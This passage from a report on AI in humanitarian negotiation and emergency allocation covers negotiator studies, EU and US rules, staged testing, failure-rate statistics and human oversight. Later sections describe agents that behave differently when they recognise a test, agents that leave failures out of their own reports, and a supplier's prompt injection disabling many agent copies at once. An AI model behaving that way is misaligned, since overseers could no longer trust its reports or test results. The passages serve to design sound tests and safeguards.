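| Setting out options with their risks | Telling them which option to choose |
| Training newcomers and preserving past cases | Replacing personal contact with the other side |

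Negotiators objected to recommendations because the right amount of risk depends on how many lives are at stake and what else they could try. They also had reason to be cautious about ChatGPT's plans because, in a hostage case, it gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers.

The negotiators were surprisingly relaxed about factual errors because they already check information with colleagues and contacts in the field. One said he worried less about open disputes over facts than about both sides wrongly believing they agreed. However, Ma and colleagues did not test whether negotiators caught the AI's errors, and participants worried that novices would miss them. Everyone used ChatGPT before the prototype, so practice with the task may explain some of the preference for the prototype. The study measured opinions, and nobody used either tool in a real negotiation.

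### What has changed since 2024

Training for negotiators has moved from discussing AI to building AI assistants. In September 2025, Frontline Associates, a network of negotiators, taught members to make their own assistants to help them use negotiation tools such as the Island of Agreements. The University of Geneva's *Advanced Course on AI-Enhanced Negotiation in Health Emergencies* teaches health and aid workers to do the same. AI can also play the other side in practice negotiations. United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* describes a workshop on simulated stakeholders for this purpose.

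Aid organisations have been slower to adapt to AI than their staff. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that much of the sector's AI use comes from individuals using commercial tools. A negotiator may therefore be deciding alone which details of a conflict to send to a technology company.

*Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which GPT-4 filled in planning templates in seconds, while people took a week or more. GPT-4's versions scored 0.92 to 0.93 out of 1 for similarity to those of practitioners. But this score mainly reflects whether two texts cover similar matter, so contradictory statements such as "guards may receive food" and "guards may not receive food" could score as very similar.

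In the 2026 experiment on the camp case, Ma and colleagues gave 800 members of the public 15 minutes to prepare from 15 documents. One group had only the documents and a notepad, and a second also had a chatbot. A third had a chatbot and a finished AI analysis organized around the negotiators' standard tools. The fourth built the same kind of analysis by talking to the chatbot. Participants then answered questions about the case and could consult their notes and any AI material.

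AI raised the average share of important points that people covered by 3.65 percentage points. The two structured versions added another 2.36 points over plain chat. People with AI also addressed about 8 points more of the disputed issues in their proposed deals, but they did not identify detectably more of the risks. This is worrying because a fuller proposal can contain more promises that go wrong.

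The participants were not professional negotiators, and about half had no negotiating experience. The chatbot was GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning turned off, so a stronger model might have pointed out more dangers. Participants rarely asked the AI to check or challenge its analysis, and a stronger model might not change that.

### The case against delegating the talks

A leak could endanger people as well as weaken a negotiating position. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 89 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a community aid network, and interviewed 15. One volunteer who had worked on the front lines said that for a time "having a phone was itself a crime". Armed men could search it and treat a message as proof of support for the enemy. Running the model on the aid worker's own computer would keep the file from a technology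 company, but not from a soldier who seized the computer.

People may also follow rules about what to enter into AI tools less strictly as they use the tools more. One negotiator in the 2024 study was at first very worried about confidentiality but later felt comfortable uploading transcripts, though not secret documents. In Sudan, three volunteers who said they kept sensitive details out of AI tools also described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records, though they may have removed identifying details first.

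Trust is harder to replace than secrecy. When a commander lets a convoy through, he relies on the negotiator's word that it carries no weapons, and she relies on his word that the guards will hold their fire. A mask buyer can protect a payment by putting it in escrow, but money can't make up for a driver's death. A human negotiator can visit the commander, vouch for her colleagues and return if something goes wrong. An AI agent can send messages, but it has no personal safety or standing to risk when it makes a promise.

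This argument rests mainly on what aid workers say about their own profession. Militia commanders were not asked in these studies whether they would deal with software. Some might be content to arrange a routine delivery that way, particularly with an organisation they already knew. The argument is stronger for a first agreement, before either side has a record of keeping its word.

An agent also can't look up local knowledge that nobody has written down. A Sudanese volunteer said that changes in prices and exchange rates could make a project's budget wrong within a week. Another said that many people near the border with Chad don't understand Arabic. Only 49% of those surveyed agreed that AI understands Sudan's words, places and context.

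A mistake in any of these areas can lead an agent to make a promise that gets people killed. Suppose an agent arranges for four buses of civilians to pass a checkpoint at 14:00, but the commander it dealt with no longer controls that checkpoint. The guards aren't expecting the buses and may shoot. Drones are already killing or injuring record numbers of aid workers, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drones are breaking the deal that once kept aid workers safe*.

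A promise that crosses a red line can also do harm later. If an agent offers food to the camp's guards, Food Without Borders must either break its own rule or go back on the offer. If it goes back on the offer, the commander could close the road to every aid organisation.

### The case for more automation

Delay also kills people, and a week of preparation may be useless to families who need to leave tonight. Several negotiators who tried the prototype said it would save hours of work. When people keep the final decision, they can also fail to use good proposals, as players did with the adviser's proposals in the chip-trading game.

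Concluding agreements faster increases both the benefit and the harm. Suppose one agreement in a hundred contains a fatal mistake. A team that concludes ten agreements a year would make such a mistake about once a decade, while an agent that concluded 500 would make about five a year. The agent's agreements would also let aid workers reach far more people. Whether the agent would do more good overall depends on how many people each agreement saves and whether its error rate is as low as the team's.

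An AI that kept records of past negotiations could help even if it never spoke to the other side. One negotiator said that organisations had lost their knowledge of talks from 20 years ago, although they faced "the same people and challenges". A new negotiator would benefit from learning that the commander they face once accepted civilian workers in return for a faster delivery. But leaking such an archive would be very damaging. Participants suggested using AI to remove identifying details from old cases, which would make them safer but less useful for dealing with that commander.

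Automation can help most where no trained negotiator is present. Sudan's network has more than 26,000 volunteers, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) reports that they have helped over 11.5 million people, partly by evacuating them. A volunteer stopped at a checkpoint can either use whatever help she can get from her phone or go without, so it doesn't matter that an expert could do better.

Of the volunteers surveyed, 55% already used generative AI in their work, though mostly for other purposes. One used Google's Gemini to check whether shadows would fall on a dialysis centre's solar panels, then asked the engineer, who had already allowed for them. A negotiator at a checkpoint may have nobody who can check the AI's answer. Ali and colleagues conclude that in war, AI is most useful where its answers are hardest to verify. War can also make AI unavailable, and only 45% of those surveyed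 had a stable enough internet connection.

### Preparing, advising, mediating and committing

Much of the disagreement disappears when we consider AI's possible roles separately. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* distinguishes AI that works behind a negotiator, beside her, between the parties, or in front as an agent. In humanitarian talks, these positions roughly match preparing, advising, mediating, and making commitments.

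| Role | Example in the camp case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Summarise the 15 documents | Interviews and trials with negotiators, and an experiment with 800 other people |
| Advising | Recommend an offer to the commander | Expert scoring of advice on three real conflicts |
| Mediating | Talk to both sides and suggest terms | Tests in much safer settings |
| Committing | Promise the commander a delivery | Apparently no published tests |

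Chatbots have scored poorly in tests of their advice on conflict resolution. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution, gave six leading chatbots scenarios from Syria, Sudan and Mexico. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) reports that two teams of five researchers scored the answers on ten aspects of professional practice, and the average was about 27 out of 100. When IFIT repeated the test a year later, the average rose to 37.1, and the best model, ChatGPT, scored 47.0, still below the pass mark of 50 (*AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing*, IFIT, 2026).

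In 2025, the chatbots often proposed dangerous actions without adequate warnings. They also gave advice without asking about the facts or the user's aims, a fault the negotiators in the 2024 study had noticed too. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities Press Release* (2025) shows that added instructions markedly improved the weakest areas, so some of the failure came from how people set up the chatbots. The scores measure whether advice follows good practice, not what would happen to somebody who acted on it.

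An AI mediator could talk to each side privately and at any hour. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes one that prepares people for mediation and writes a report for the human mediator. Its developers compared it with a human mediator on a conflict between roommates. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes AI helping negotiators from nine African countries find common ground before climate talks, though these negotiators were allies rather than opposing sides.

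Enemies would have much less reason to confide in a mediator. To plan an evacuation route, the mediator might need the locations of each side's fighters and mines, and either side could suspect that the other controlled the software. The mediator in the earlier trading experiment did well partly because it received everyone's true values, which warring parties would probably hide.

An AI agent that makes commitments on behalf of an aid organisation would need the trust of both the organisation and the other side. It might begin with small changes to a deal that people had already made. If a negotiator and a commander had agreed that a convoy could pass on any morning that week, the agent could propose moving the trip from Tuesday to Wednesday when rain closed the road. The convoy should still wait until someone at the checkpoint confirmed that the guards knew about the change.

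## What must be shown before an agent may allocate on its own

An aid organisation can largely decide for itself whether an agent may move a convoy from Tuesday to Wednesday. An ambulance service in the European Union will soon have less freedom. The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves its most detailed duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Annex III* lists them, and one entry covers three uses of AI in emergencies:

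- AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls
- AI that dispatches police, firefighters, medical aid and other first responders, or sets the order in which they go out
- AI that triages patients in emergency healthcare

The list also includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare.

### How the EU reads its own list

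The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) leave each country to designate its first responders, but suggest that these may include organisations that carry out search, rescue and evacuation. Leaving the final decision to a person does not exempt a system from the high-risk category. For example, the draft classes as high-risk a tool that recommends where to send wildfire crews and one that alerts call-takers to life-threatening calls waiting in a queue.

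An exception for narrow or preparatory tasks covers a tool that interprets flood or fire data before an emergency, provided that analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the resulting priorities. An agent that allocates on its own is unlikely to qualify, because nobody would confirm its priorities. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the draft also covers linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. An agency therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing one dispatcher into several smaller agents. The Commission may still change the draft.

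The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, lists the provider's duties, including managing risks, keeping automatic logs, making human oversight possible and registering the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) requires providers to test systems against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand, and to design systems so that people can overrule or stop them. It requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

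Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how most high-risk AI systems would affect fundamental rights before deploying them. They must also keep the assessment up to date and tell people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

None of these duties applied to emergency agents yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. The current dates are:

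| System | Date |
|---|---|
| New systems on the Annex III list, including dispatch | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as some triage software that counts as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A public ambulance service that introduced a dispatch agent in early 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. A private hospital that introduced a triage agent that year might never have to comply unless someone significantly changed the agent's design.

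### Federal rules in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House budget office, sets out the comparable American rules, which apply only to federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on health, safety, access to critical government services or certain other interests. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is used for safety-critical functions of emergency services or to determine patients' diagnosis or treatment. As in the EU, human oversight does not change the classification.

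Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must assess the likely impact, have someone who did not help develop the system review that assessment, and get the signature of the official who accepts the risk. During use, it must monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must add a fail-safe where feasible and offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate.

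Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a handful of departments missed the deadline. It names the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, among the lagging agencies.

Two exceptions could matter in a disaster. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still apply the required practices where practicable. The same officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". During a hurricane, officials could make that argument about almost any requirement that takes time. They must report a waiver to the budget office within 30 days, but the agent may have allocated all the resources by then. An agency would do better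 to decide before hurricane season which requirements it could safely waive.

### Agents outside both sets of rules

Many of the agents that could affect patients most are probably exempt. In the table, "probably" marks an interpretation that a regulator could reject.

| Agent | On the EU's high-risk list? | Under the US federal rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks emergency calls or sends ambulances | Yes | Yes, at a federal agency |
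| Ranks patients in an emergency department | Yes | Yes, at a federal hospital |
| Sends buses for an evacuation service | Probably, if national law treats the service as a first responder | Probably, at a federal agency |
| Divides oxygen among hospitals | Probably not | Probably, at a federal agency |
| Buys masks for a hospital | Probably not | Only at a federal hospital, and only if the effect on health is significant |
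| Sells masks to a hospital | No | No |
| Negotiates a convoy's passage for a charity | Probably not | No |

The oxygen agent is probably outside the EU list because it judges hospitals' claims, not individuals'. For the same reason, the rule on public benefits does not cover AI that assesses companies' reimbursement claims, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*. In the United States, a county's evacuation agent and a private hospital's purchasing agent are outside the federal rules because neither belongs to a federal agency.

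The American rules also exclude software that follows only human-written instructions. A formula like Stanford's would be exempt even in a federal hospital. Other laws still apply to exempt systems, including those on contracts, public purchasing and medical negligence. To find out whether its oxygen agent is safe, an agency needs the same evidence even when the law doesn't require it.

### Six steps towards authority

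Neither set of rules specifies how many tests are enough or in what order to run them. An agency could use six steps, each testing the agent under conditions the earlier steps did not cover.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay past emergencies | Misread data, broken limits, people left out | How other parties would have reacted | The agent breaks a fixed limit or does worse than a simple rule |
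| Simulate adaptive and dishonest opponents | Weaknesses that a supplier could exploit | How often real suppliers would exploit them | An opponent finds a trick that keeps working |
| Hold exercises with staff | Whether people notice errors and can take over | How often rare errors happen | Staff take over too late to prevent the harm |
| Run in shadow mode | Errors on current, incomplete data | What the agent's choices would have caused | The agent makes more serious errors than staff, overall or for any group |
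| Grant small authority limits | Real prices, deliveries and reactions | Behaviour in a severe shortage | The agent exceeds its authority or reports something false |
| Widen one limit at a time | Problems that grow with scale | How it would handle an unprecedented disaster | Losses pass a ceiling set beforehand |

Replaying a past emergency can overstate an LLM agent's skill because the agent may have read about the emergency during training. In a replay of January 2020, it might buy masks early simply because its training data covers what happened in March. Testers can change the names, dates and quantities, and use unpublished cases. They should also include false alarms, because an agent tested only on real disasters could get a perfect score by stockpiling every time.

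The simulated suppliers should learn from each round. If a false delivery date persuades the agent to pay a deposit, the supplier should repeat the trick, vary it and share it with other suppliers. Some suppliers should be honest but slow or badly organised. Otherwise an agent could pass the test by rejecting every supplier, which would leave a real hospital without supplies.

An exercise can include failures that are hard to simulate. The organisers could cut the internet connection halfway through, send home the official who approves large orders, and enter a wrong stock figure without telling anyone. They should record how long staff take to notice each failure and regain control. If a bad transfer leaves the building after 20 minutes and staff need 35 to stop it, the agent should not make transfers, however rarely it errs.

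Shadow mode tests allocation much better than bargaining. When an agent and a dispatcher each choose where to send one ambulance, the agency can compare the two choices in full. But suppose a seller accepts a buyer's offer of $5.20 for a mask, and the shadow agent would have offered $4.80. Nobody knows whether the seller would have accepted $4.80, made a counteroffer or sold to someone else. A bargaining agent therefore reaches the fifth step with most of its skill untested against real opponents.

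An agent's first independent decisions should have small stakes. The agent might buy gloves from vetted suppliers, up to $2,000 an order and $10,000 a week, while the agency randomly gives half of the orders to staff. The direct loss before the weekly review would be at most $10,000. The agency could later raise the price limit, the quantity or the range of goods, but changing all three at once would make it hard to find the cause of a failure. The agency should return to the first step for each new class of decision, because success with gloves reveals little about ventilators, and for each new version of the model.

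### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose an agent handles n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

An agency that wants to show a failure rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 clean cases.

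| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that fails one time in four could still complete ten exercises without a failure. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because an agent that made 2,000 allocation decisions in a disaster could make 20 serious mistakes at that rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake.

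A single failure raises the number of cases an agency needs to show a failure rate below 1% to about 475. Developers can't just fix the fault and discard the failed case, because the repaired agent is a different system. Its count has to restart on cases the developers haven't seen.

The test also rejects many agents that are good enough. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure. An agency should therefore decide beforehand how many more cases to run after a failure, because testers who continue until the figures look good will eventually approve a bad agent.

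### When 300 cases count as 28

The calculation assumes that one case gives no information about the next. Cases from the same disaster break this assumption because they share the same weather, suppliers, road closures and faulty data. A standard correction divides the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases from each disaster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose an agent handles 300 orders without a failure, 100 in each of three floods, and the correlation is 0.1. The divisor is 10.9, so the 300 orders are worth only about 28 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 11%.

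Waiting for 300 more disasters would take too long. The United States has recently averaged 23 weather disasters a year that cost at least $1 billion each. At that rate the wait would be 13 years, and the agency would have replaced the model many times by then. The disasters would also include droughts, hailstorms and hurricanes, and good performance in a drought is poor evidence of good performance in a hurricane.

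Copies of one model can also fail together. Suppose 50 hospitals each use an agent with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a billion. If all 50 agents run the same model, one prompt injection sent by a supplier could make them all fail at once, and the chance of that on a given day could be as high as 1%. The average is 0.5 failures a day in both cases, but a region that can cover for one hospital that has bought useless masks can't do so for all 50.

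The similarity that helped identical copies coordinate in the robot tests would also make them repeat each other's mistakes. Hospitals could reduce the risk by using models from different companies and installing updates at different times. This would only partly protect them, because different models may have been trained on much of the same text and may all read the same wrong stock figure.

An agency can't prove from past cases that an agent will almost never fail in a major disaster, but it can limit how much money a failure costs. It can cap spending for each agent and for the whole region, and enforce the caps with software that does not use a language model. These caps work even when every copy of the agent makes the same mistake.

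### A guardrail test that measured the wrong thing

Agencies can easily run thousands of simulated cases, but running more cases does not help if the simulation measures the wrong thing. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this problem in their own work. They simulated hotel bookings with LLM agents as buyers and sellers, and tested two guardrails. One blocked talk of the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other stopped sellers from forcing optional extras, such as breakfast, into the basic price.

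The guardrails seemed to raise the total surplus substantially. But the guarded sellers also used a form that listed extras separately, and software picked the best combination for the buyer. Without the guardrails, the buyer had to accept or reject a single bundle. Zhu and Chang reran the test with the same form and selection method for both groups.

| Size of model | Gain in the first test | Gain with the same form and choice | 95% interval for the second gain |
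|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 | −8.1 to +23.8 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 | −1.5 to +56.6 |

Most of the apparent benefit with the smallest model came from the form. With the 3-billion model, the gain became a loss.

Chance also exaggerated some results. With the largest model, the four buyers who seemed to benefit most gained an average of 229. When Zhu and Chang ran each of these cases three more times, the average fell to 38, and one of the four gains became a loss of 68. Results selected for being extreme usually shrink when repeated because they are partly due to luck.

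The sellers did not reliably pursue profit either. Those told to press hard for it earned 33.8 on average, while those with the ordinary instructions earned 57.5. This check covered only three buyers, so it doesn't show that such instructions generally backfire. But a test of protection against greedy sellers needs sellers that reliably pursue profit.

Zhu and Chang therefore also wrote two sellers as ordinary programs. When the seller always maximised its profit, the guardrails gave buyers 44.0 more but the seller lost 68.5, so the total fell by 24.5. When the seller was built to force unwanted extras on buyers, the buyers again gained 44.0, but the seller lost only 25.3, so the total rose by 18.7. Measuring only the buyers' gain would have missed this difference.

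They propose four checks before anyone draws a conclusion from such a simulation:

- The agents respond to the incentives that the test assumes.
- Only the safeguard differs between the groups.
- The result survives repeated runs.
- The accounts show each side's gain as well as the total.

Applying these standards, the researchers rejected their first result as invalid and called the corrected one inconclusive. The study used small models from one family, so it is not evidence that guardrails fail in general.

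Suppose a hospital tests a prompt-injection filter by giving the protected agent a structured quotation form and the unprotected agent ordinary emails. If the protected agent does better, the form may be the only reason. The hospital should test both formats with and without the filter. It should also include a supplier programmed to cheat in a known way, because results that don't reveal that supplier can't show that the others are honest.

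### Agents that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the agent behaves differently outside it, or if testers rely on the agent's own account of its work. That account may leave out an obstacle that stopped the agent, such as a missing file.

In an emergency, an agent that fails at part of a task and doesn't report it could do more harm than one that refuses the task. Suppose an agent has to order oxygen from three suppliers, and one supplier's website rejects the order. If the agent reports only that it has finished ordering, the manager stops looking for oxygen. The ordering software should therefore count an order as placed only when it receives a confirmation number from the supplier, whatever the agent reports. Testers should also break a file, a website or a connection on purpose and check whether the agent reports the failure.

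Language models can also show signs of knowing they are being tested. These signs weaken the evidence from simulations and exercises, although they don't prove that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. If an agent recognised 200 of the 300 cases it handled without failure as tests, a cautious agency would count only the other 100, which raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 1% to 3%. In practice, nobody can be sure which cases the agent recognised.

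Shadow mode helps because the cases are real, but an agent might notice that its orders never arrive. The agency can give it the same tools and messages it would have with real authority, and use separate software to intercept its orders. It can also run matching cases with and without obvious signs of a test, such as a supplier called "Test Supplier 1". If the agent behaves better when the signs are there, its good results in exercises are unreliable. Auditors should keep checking random cases after the agent gains authority, since only those cases are certain to have real consequences.

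### Staff, a simple rule and the agent

An agency should compare the agent with what its staff do now and with a simple rule, using the same cases and information for all three. An agent may do better than exhausted staff only because it keeps track of every case, which a short program could also do. In the rescue simulations, a fixed rule did better than every language model. A fourth option, staff working with the agent's advice, is also worth testing.

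The agency should judge an agent by what happens to people, as far as it can observe this. For triage, it could count deaths and patients who got worse while waiting. For supplies, it could measure the share of need met in time with goods that work, and the shortages caused at other hospitals. Price and speed matter too, but an agent has failed if it saves money on masks that arrive too late.

Averages can hide serious harm to a small group. In this invented example, a town has to evacuate 1,000 people, 50 of whom use wheelchairs.

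| Evacuated in time | Staff | Simple rule | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users (50) | 35 (70%) | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| Everyone else (950) | 817 (86%) | 836 (88%) | 884 (93%) |
| Total | 852 (85%) | 876 (88%) | 904 (90%) |

The agent evacuates the most people, perhaps because buses without ramps load faster, but it leaves 30 wheelchair users behind. If the agency had decided beforehand that no group may do worse than under current practice, the agent would fail. Without that condition, someone would probably approve the agent, citing the 52 extra people it evacuated.

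The groups should include people whom earlier systems missed, such as those without phones, speakers of minority languages and patients of small rural hospitals. Each group also needs enough cases. If wheelchair users make up 5% of cases, the agency needs about 6,000 cases to get 300 that involve them. It could instead build tests around wheelchair users.

### When human review makes decisions worse

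Both sets of rules call for human oversight, but a person who can overrule a system doesn't always improve its decisions. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) analyses this mathematically, using a reviewer who has information the software lacks but may have different priorities from the organisation. In this model, passing the decision to the reviewer helps only if the organisation would make the same choice given the same information.

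For example, an ambulance service might want to send a crew whenever the chance of a life-threatening emergency is at least 20%, while an overworked call-taker sends one only when it is at least 50%. The software estimates the chance for one call at 30%. Suppose listening to the caller would change the call-taker's estimate to either 10% or 40%. He would send nobody either way, so the service would do better to send a crew based on the software's estimate. If listening would change his estimate to either 10% or 60%, he would send a crew exactly when the service wanted one, and his review would help.

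Few services know their staff's thresholds so precisely, but they can compare overrides with what later happened to the patients, and should do so even if overrides are rare. In an experiment on a standard dataset, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues found that reviewers could greatly change the overall result by altering only a limited number of recommendations (*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, 2024). For example, if an agent divides 1,000 hospital places equally between two districts and reviewers move 50 of them from one district to the other, the split becomes 550 to 450.

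Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend clearly defining the reviewer's role and giving reviewers suitable information. A nurse might overrule an agent because she knows that a patient's condition has changed or that a ventilator is broken. She should not overrule it just because she would rank the patients differently, unless the hospital has given her that discretion. If she could record her reason by tapping it on a short list, the hospital could check later which overrides helped and whether overrides favoured any group.

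### Overriding a decision and appealing against it

An override is useful only if somebody can still reverse the decision. A stop button that prevents new orders doesn't cancel those the agent has already placed. The agent should keep a list of its open commitments, with the deadline for cancelling each one, and staff should have a copy they can read without the agent. Irreversible decisions still need approval first. Each shift also needs a named person with the authority to stop the agent, and a deputy.

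Appeals have to be fast enough to change the outcome. A patient who loses the last intensive-care bed needs another doctor to review the decision within minutes, while a family that did not get emergency cash may be able to wait a few days. People should be able to appeal in person and through a relative, a nurse or a local official, because the people a phone-based system missed may not have a phone. They should also learn the main reason for the decision, because a household can fix a blocked account only if it knows the account was the problem.

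An appeals process also needs supplies held in reserve. If a depot has already shipped all 100 units of oxygen, it has none left for a hospital that proves its claim was wrongly cut. The depot could hold back five units for the first six hours, then release them under the ordinary rule if nobody has appealed. But a patient could need those five units immediately, so the right reserve depends on how often appeals succeed.

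### When the network fails

An agent that loses contact with its principal should not keep its full authority indefinitely. The agency can set the authority to expire, for example 30 minutes after the last confirmed contact. The agent might then finish deliveries that staff have already approved but make no new commitments. Simply switching off a dispatch agent could lead to deaths, so the expiry of its authority has to trigger a procedure that people can carry out at once.

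That procedure should need only paper, radios and the staff on duty. It could include a printed list of current stocks and promises, updated every hour, and a simple rule such as the equal split with a cap. The rule will often be less fair or efficient than the agent, but staff can apply it immediately and explain it to the people affected. They need regular practice without the agent, or they may lose the skill before they have to use it.

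A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one. Suppose a flood cuts the network in two and a copy of the agent keeps running on each side. If each copy promises all 100 units of oxygen in the depot, hospitals will expect 200. The agency can prevent this by setting a quota beforehand, say 50 units, that each copy may promise without contacting the other. Some oxygen may then sit unused on one side while the other runs short, until a driver with a radio can carry it across.
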